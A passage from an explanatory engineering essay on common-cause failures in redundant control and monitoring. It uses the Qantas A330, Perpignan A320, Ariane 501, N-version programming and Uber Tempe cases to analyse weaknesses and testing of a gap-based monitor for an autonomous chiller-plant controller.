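Comparing two controllers reveals a fault only if it affects them differently. If both rely on the same broken sensor, the gap in cost between them can stay flat. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or wrong assumption affects both controllers, or a controller and its monitor. The best-documented cases come from aircraft, a rocket and a test car. None of these systems tracked a gap in cost, so they are only analogies, but they show in detail how supposedly separate systems can go wrong together.

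### Command and monitor channels

On Airbus airliners, computers move the control surfaces, such as the elevators that pitch the nose up or down. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes each of these computers as two computers side by side. The command channel calculates the movement and drives the surface. The monitor channel runs different software and checks the command channel's results. If their results differ significantly, relays disconnect the whole computer and a standby takes over almost instantly.

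The channels can't agree exactly. If an elevator moves at 40 degrees a second and the channels read its position 10 milliseconds apart, the readings differ by 0.4 degrees even when nothing is wrong. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, say 1 degree, and a minimum time the difference must last, say 0.1 seconds. With those settings, an error of 0.9 degrees could go undetected for the whole flight, and a runaway elevator could move 5 degrees before the relays opened.

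*Oscillatory Failure Case detection for new generation Airbus aircraft* (Lavigne, Zolghadri and colleagues, 2008) describes how engineers choose these settings for faults that make a control surface oscillate. The loads on the aircraft's structure determine how small an oscillation the monitor has to detect and how quickly. If the monitor can't detect and stop an oscillation of a certain size, the structure has to be strong enough to withstand it. The operator of a chiller plant could likewise start by deciding how much waste is acceptable to leave undetected.

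An intermittent fault can also defeat a confirmation time. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air-data units on a Qantas A330 began sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. According to the pilots' forum discussion *AF 447 Thread No. 5*, the flight computers compared each unit with the median of the three and rejected a unit that differed by more than a set amount for over a second. FlightGlobal reports that the computers responded to shorter deviations by holding the last valid value for 1.2 seconds, but could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

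Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB (2011), found that spikes from a single unit could trigger a nose-down command. The flight recorder showed a first spike of 50.6 degrees and, nearly two minutes later, a dive that reached −0.80 g, enough to throw loose objects at the ceiling. It recorded no failure in the other two units. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. A gap alarm that triggers only after three consecutive hours of high gaps has the same weakness.

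The command and monitor channels of an aircraft computer are supposed to produce the same answer, so any lasting difference between them is a fault. An operator can't copy the aircraft computer's tolerance for disagreement, because the autonomous controller and the fallback are supposed to differ.

### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft's software used three angle-of-attack sensors to keep it from flying slowly enough to stall. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two of the French investigators, explains that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight.

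*Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces findings from the BEA's official report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). The two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because these values agreed and were normal for cruising flight.

Two faulty sensors that agree can outvote a third that is correct. If the true angle later rises to 15 degrees and a computer takes the median of the three readings (3.8, 4.2 and 15), the result is 4.2, and the working sensor looks like the faulty one.

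The crew slowed down to demonstrate the stall protection and waited for it to act, but it never did because of the frozen sensors. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle, which showed that the third sensor was working. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface fully nose-up. The nose rose to 57 degrees and he lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

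A different comparison did detect the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another estimated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The second estimate didn't depend on the frozen sensors, so the two differed. The crew missed the resulting message to check the weight.

A similar check is possible in a chiller plant, where the heat released by the cooling towers should roughly equal the heat removed from the building plus the electricity used by the chillers. A stuck water thermometer would throw off the measured balance even if both controllers relied on its readings.

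The accident is strong evidence that agreement can hide a shared fault, but we can infer little from it about how often this leads to disaster. The crew also improvised the demonstration at about 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified about 14,000 feet, and nobody corrected the trim by hand.

### Ariane 501 and its identical backup

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Both of its inertial reference systems failed at the same time, according to the European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996). Each system had its own computer, which calculated the rocket's angles and velocities (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996).

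According to BTW Media, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. The conversion had no protection against this, and the specification called for the processor to shut down after such an error. The backup unit was identical, and the two failed about one data cycle apart.

The conversion was part of a function inherited from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off. The inertial system's specification left out the new rocket's trajectory. The outside conditions had changed, and both units were built on the same outdated assumption about them.

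Comparing the outputs of identical units doesn't solve this problem. A patent published by the European Patent Office describes the general case, in which both channels contain the same design fault and produce the same wrong output, so the comparison detects no error.

In a chiller plant, the autonomous controller and the fallback might share the code that reads the weather forecast. If an unexpected value crashed that code, neither controller would produce a command, and the monitor would have no gap to calculate. If the monitor skipped the missing hours or filled them in with the last known gap, it would show −10 throughout. Missing data should therefore trigger its own alarm.

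Airbus reduces this risk by giving its backup computers different processors and software from its main ones. Traverse and colleagues also consider the backups more robust because they do less. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning broke down, the temperature rose, and both main elevator and aileron computers failed, apparently because of a component in one batch. Traverse and colleagues cite this as a case where the other computers' different design helped.

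Separate design teams can still produce similar designs. Because fewer companies now supply electronic components, two teams that choose independently increasingly pick some of the same parts. Airbus now has its teams decide together which parts will differ.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer uses the answer that most of the programs give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions written separately at two universities. Each version went through one million tests, according to the embedded-systems writer Ganssle.

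If failures are independent, the probability that two programs fail on the same input is the product of their individual probabilities. If each program fails on one input in 10,000, any given pair should fail together on one input in 100 million. Twenty-seven programs form 351 pairs, so a million tests should produce about 3.5 joint failures.

But some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, and $p$ its average over all inputs. Then

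$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

so any variation in difficulty adds joint failures. If all the failures in the example fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails one time in 100, the average is still one in 10,000. The joint failure rate rises to one in a million, and the expected number of joint failures rises from 3.5 to 351.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual program versions were extremely reliable, but that they failed together substantially more often than expected. The 1986 experiment rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

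Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Supporters of the method still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting the work. A second version may still be useful. In the example above, two programs fail together 100 times less often than one fails alone, which is a large improvement but far short of the factor of 10,000 that independence would give.

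Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for very reliable systems. Airliners, for example, have to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and a single computer would need about 114,000 years to run that long.

The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Versions from the same model might well share mistakes, so an operator shouldn't assume they are independent.

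A learned controller and a set of hand-written rules probably differ more than any two of the 27 programs did, but an unprecedented heatwave or a faulty sensor may still be difficult for both. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore make the pair look safer than it is.

### The inactive brakes in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving software, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also cites Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a factor.

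Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It was also designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

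The Volvo had its own system for warning the driver and braking automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands.

A shadow controller with its own radar can disturb the active controller, unlike one that only reads data. A correct warning from the shadow is also useless if the brakes can't accept its command. Uber solved the radar problem by changing frequencies, and it kept Volvo's system active when testing resumed in December 2018.

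Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The warning time fits the other data, since the simulation assumed detection at 50 m and a car at 44 mph covers that distance in about 2.5 seconds. The impact speeds are harder to reconcile. When braking would have begun, the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph limit that NTSB gives for the pedestrian and cyclist function. NTSB also says the function can cut speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, which would leave the car at about 14 to 16 mph, not under 10.

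The main result is still plausible. Slowing the car by 28 mph at 0.92 g, the deceleration police measured on that road, would have delayed it by about a second. A person walks roughly 1.5 m in that time, which could be enough to get out of the car's path.

Other assumptions favour the Volvo system. The simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly on a dark road and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. The 17 successes in 20 variations also don't mean the system had an 85% chance of avoiding the crash, because the variations covered a range of possible movements without weighting them by likelihood.

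A separate track test by Thatcham Research is better evidence. In that test, the same model of car, travelling at the same speed, either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded only that the system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

A reconstruction of a known crash also can't show how often the fallback would have braked unnecessarily. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. At a rate of one needless emergency stop per thousand trips, the fallback would have made 50 such stops, each with some risk of a rear-end collision. Estimating the gap fairly would require simulating ordinary trips as well.

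### Failure cases for the gap signal

The cases below combine these accidents with the problems from earlier sections. All figures are for the invented chiller plant, in kWh per hour.

| What goes wrong | Trace it leaves | Countermeasure | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both controllers degrade together | The gap stays at −10 while both costs rise, say to 130 and 140, or a heat balance stops adding up | A separate alarm on the autonomous controller's own cost, adjusted for weather; sensors that neither controller uses | A shared error that looks plausible and doesn't upset any independent check |
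| Someone retunes the fallback, or it decays | The gap jumps at a software release, or improves while the autonomous controller's own cost stays the same | Version records; a fixed set of recorded days to replay through each new version | Decay in equipment that only the fallback uses, or in the skills of a human fallback |
| The plant model goes stale | The model's prediction error for the controller in charge rises | Correction with metered hours under the fallback | Errors that appear between trials or in untested weather |
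| Normal seasonal change looks like drift | The alarm returns in the same weather each year | A normal gap fitted to weather, with at least a year of reference data | Unprecedented weather, or a real fault that starts with the season |
| The reference value absorbs slow drift | Successive reference values creep upwards without an alarm | A second chart with a fixed reference, which changes only after an inspection | Drift that was already present when engineers set the reference |
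| A rare hazard hardly moves the average | Isolated near misses, or nothing at all | A boundary check in every control cycle; a separate count of near misses | Hazards that have never occurred and that the boundary check doesn't model |
| The cost measure omits the harm | The gap improves while complaints, wear or room temperatures get worse | Separate limits on comfort and wear; regular reviews of what the cost includes | Harm that nobody measures |

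Some of these countermeasures work against each other. Frequent updates to the reference value prevent seasonal false alarms but hide slow drift. Suppose the gap worsens by 0.5 kWh an hour each week and the monitor updates its reference weekly. New readings are about 0.5 above the reference, well below the CUSUM's allowance of 4. After 20 weeks, the autonomous controller has lost its whole advantage without triggering an alarm.

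With a fixed reference of −10, the shift reaches 4 in the eighth week, and the CUSUM detects a shift of that size in 38 hours on average. A fixed reference also produces an alarm after every harmless change, such as a new tenant, so someone has to investigate before resetting it. Running both charts seems worth the extra work.

A human fallback can become less reliable even if the software doesn't change. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once for 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same road. A camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB notes that people get worse at noticing failures as automation becomes more reliable, so the better the autonomous controller performs, the less a company should rely on an untested person to take over.

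### Testing the monitor itself

If a monitor hasn't raised an alarm for a year, the plant may be healthy, or the monitor may have stopped working. Engineers can distinguish the two by fault injection, introducing an artificial fault to see whether the system responds correctly. Traverse and colleagues describe a simulation tool that can inject signals into parts of the flight-control system that testers couldn't reach on the real computer. It records each test, so engineers can repeat it on the next version and compare the results.

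The chiller plant's operator could test the alarms on a copy of the live data, without affecting the plant. Adding 8 kWh to every metered hour should trigger the CUSUM in about 10 hours. Adding the same amount to both controllers' energy figures should trigger the alarm on the autonomous controller's own energy use but not the gap alarm. Freezing the reading from a shared water thermometer should trigger the heat-balance check, and stopping the fallback's output should trigger the missing-data alarm. Adding an offset that grows by 0.5 kWh a week would test the fixed reference, and the operator could replay 20 weeks of data in minutes.

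Each test should start at a random time of day and year, because a monitor may detect a fault easily on a mild night but not in a heatwave. Each test should also cover every step up to and including the message that reaches the staff. The weight warning near Perpignan appeared correctly, but the crew didn't notice it.

Injected data can't reveal that a valve has seized or that a chiller won't start. Airbus keeps its standby computers powered so that hidden faults appear before the computers have to take over. The equivalent for the chiller plant is to let the fallback run it on a schedule, with the real machines and handover software. Tests with substitutes can miss faults, as Ariane 5's closed-loop tests did when they simulated the inertial units' outputs and so bypassed the software that later failed.

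These runs carry some risk. The crew near Perpignan was demonstrating a protective system at too low an altitude to recover when the system failed to act. A trial of the fallback should begin in mild weather with plenty of margin, and the operator should decide beforehand when to stop it, for instance if a room that has to stay below 27 °C reaches 24 °C. Later trials can move to hotter days, since success in mild weather doesn't show that the fallback can cope with a heatwave.

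After 20 successful monthly trials, the chance of failure per handover could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent and resemble a real emergency. Monthly trials are good at finding a seized valve within a month, but they can't show that the chance of a rare failure is acceptably low.
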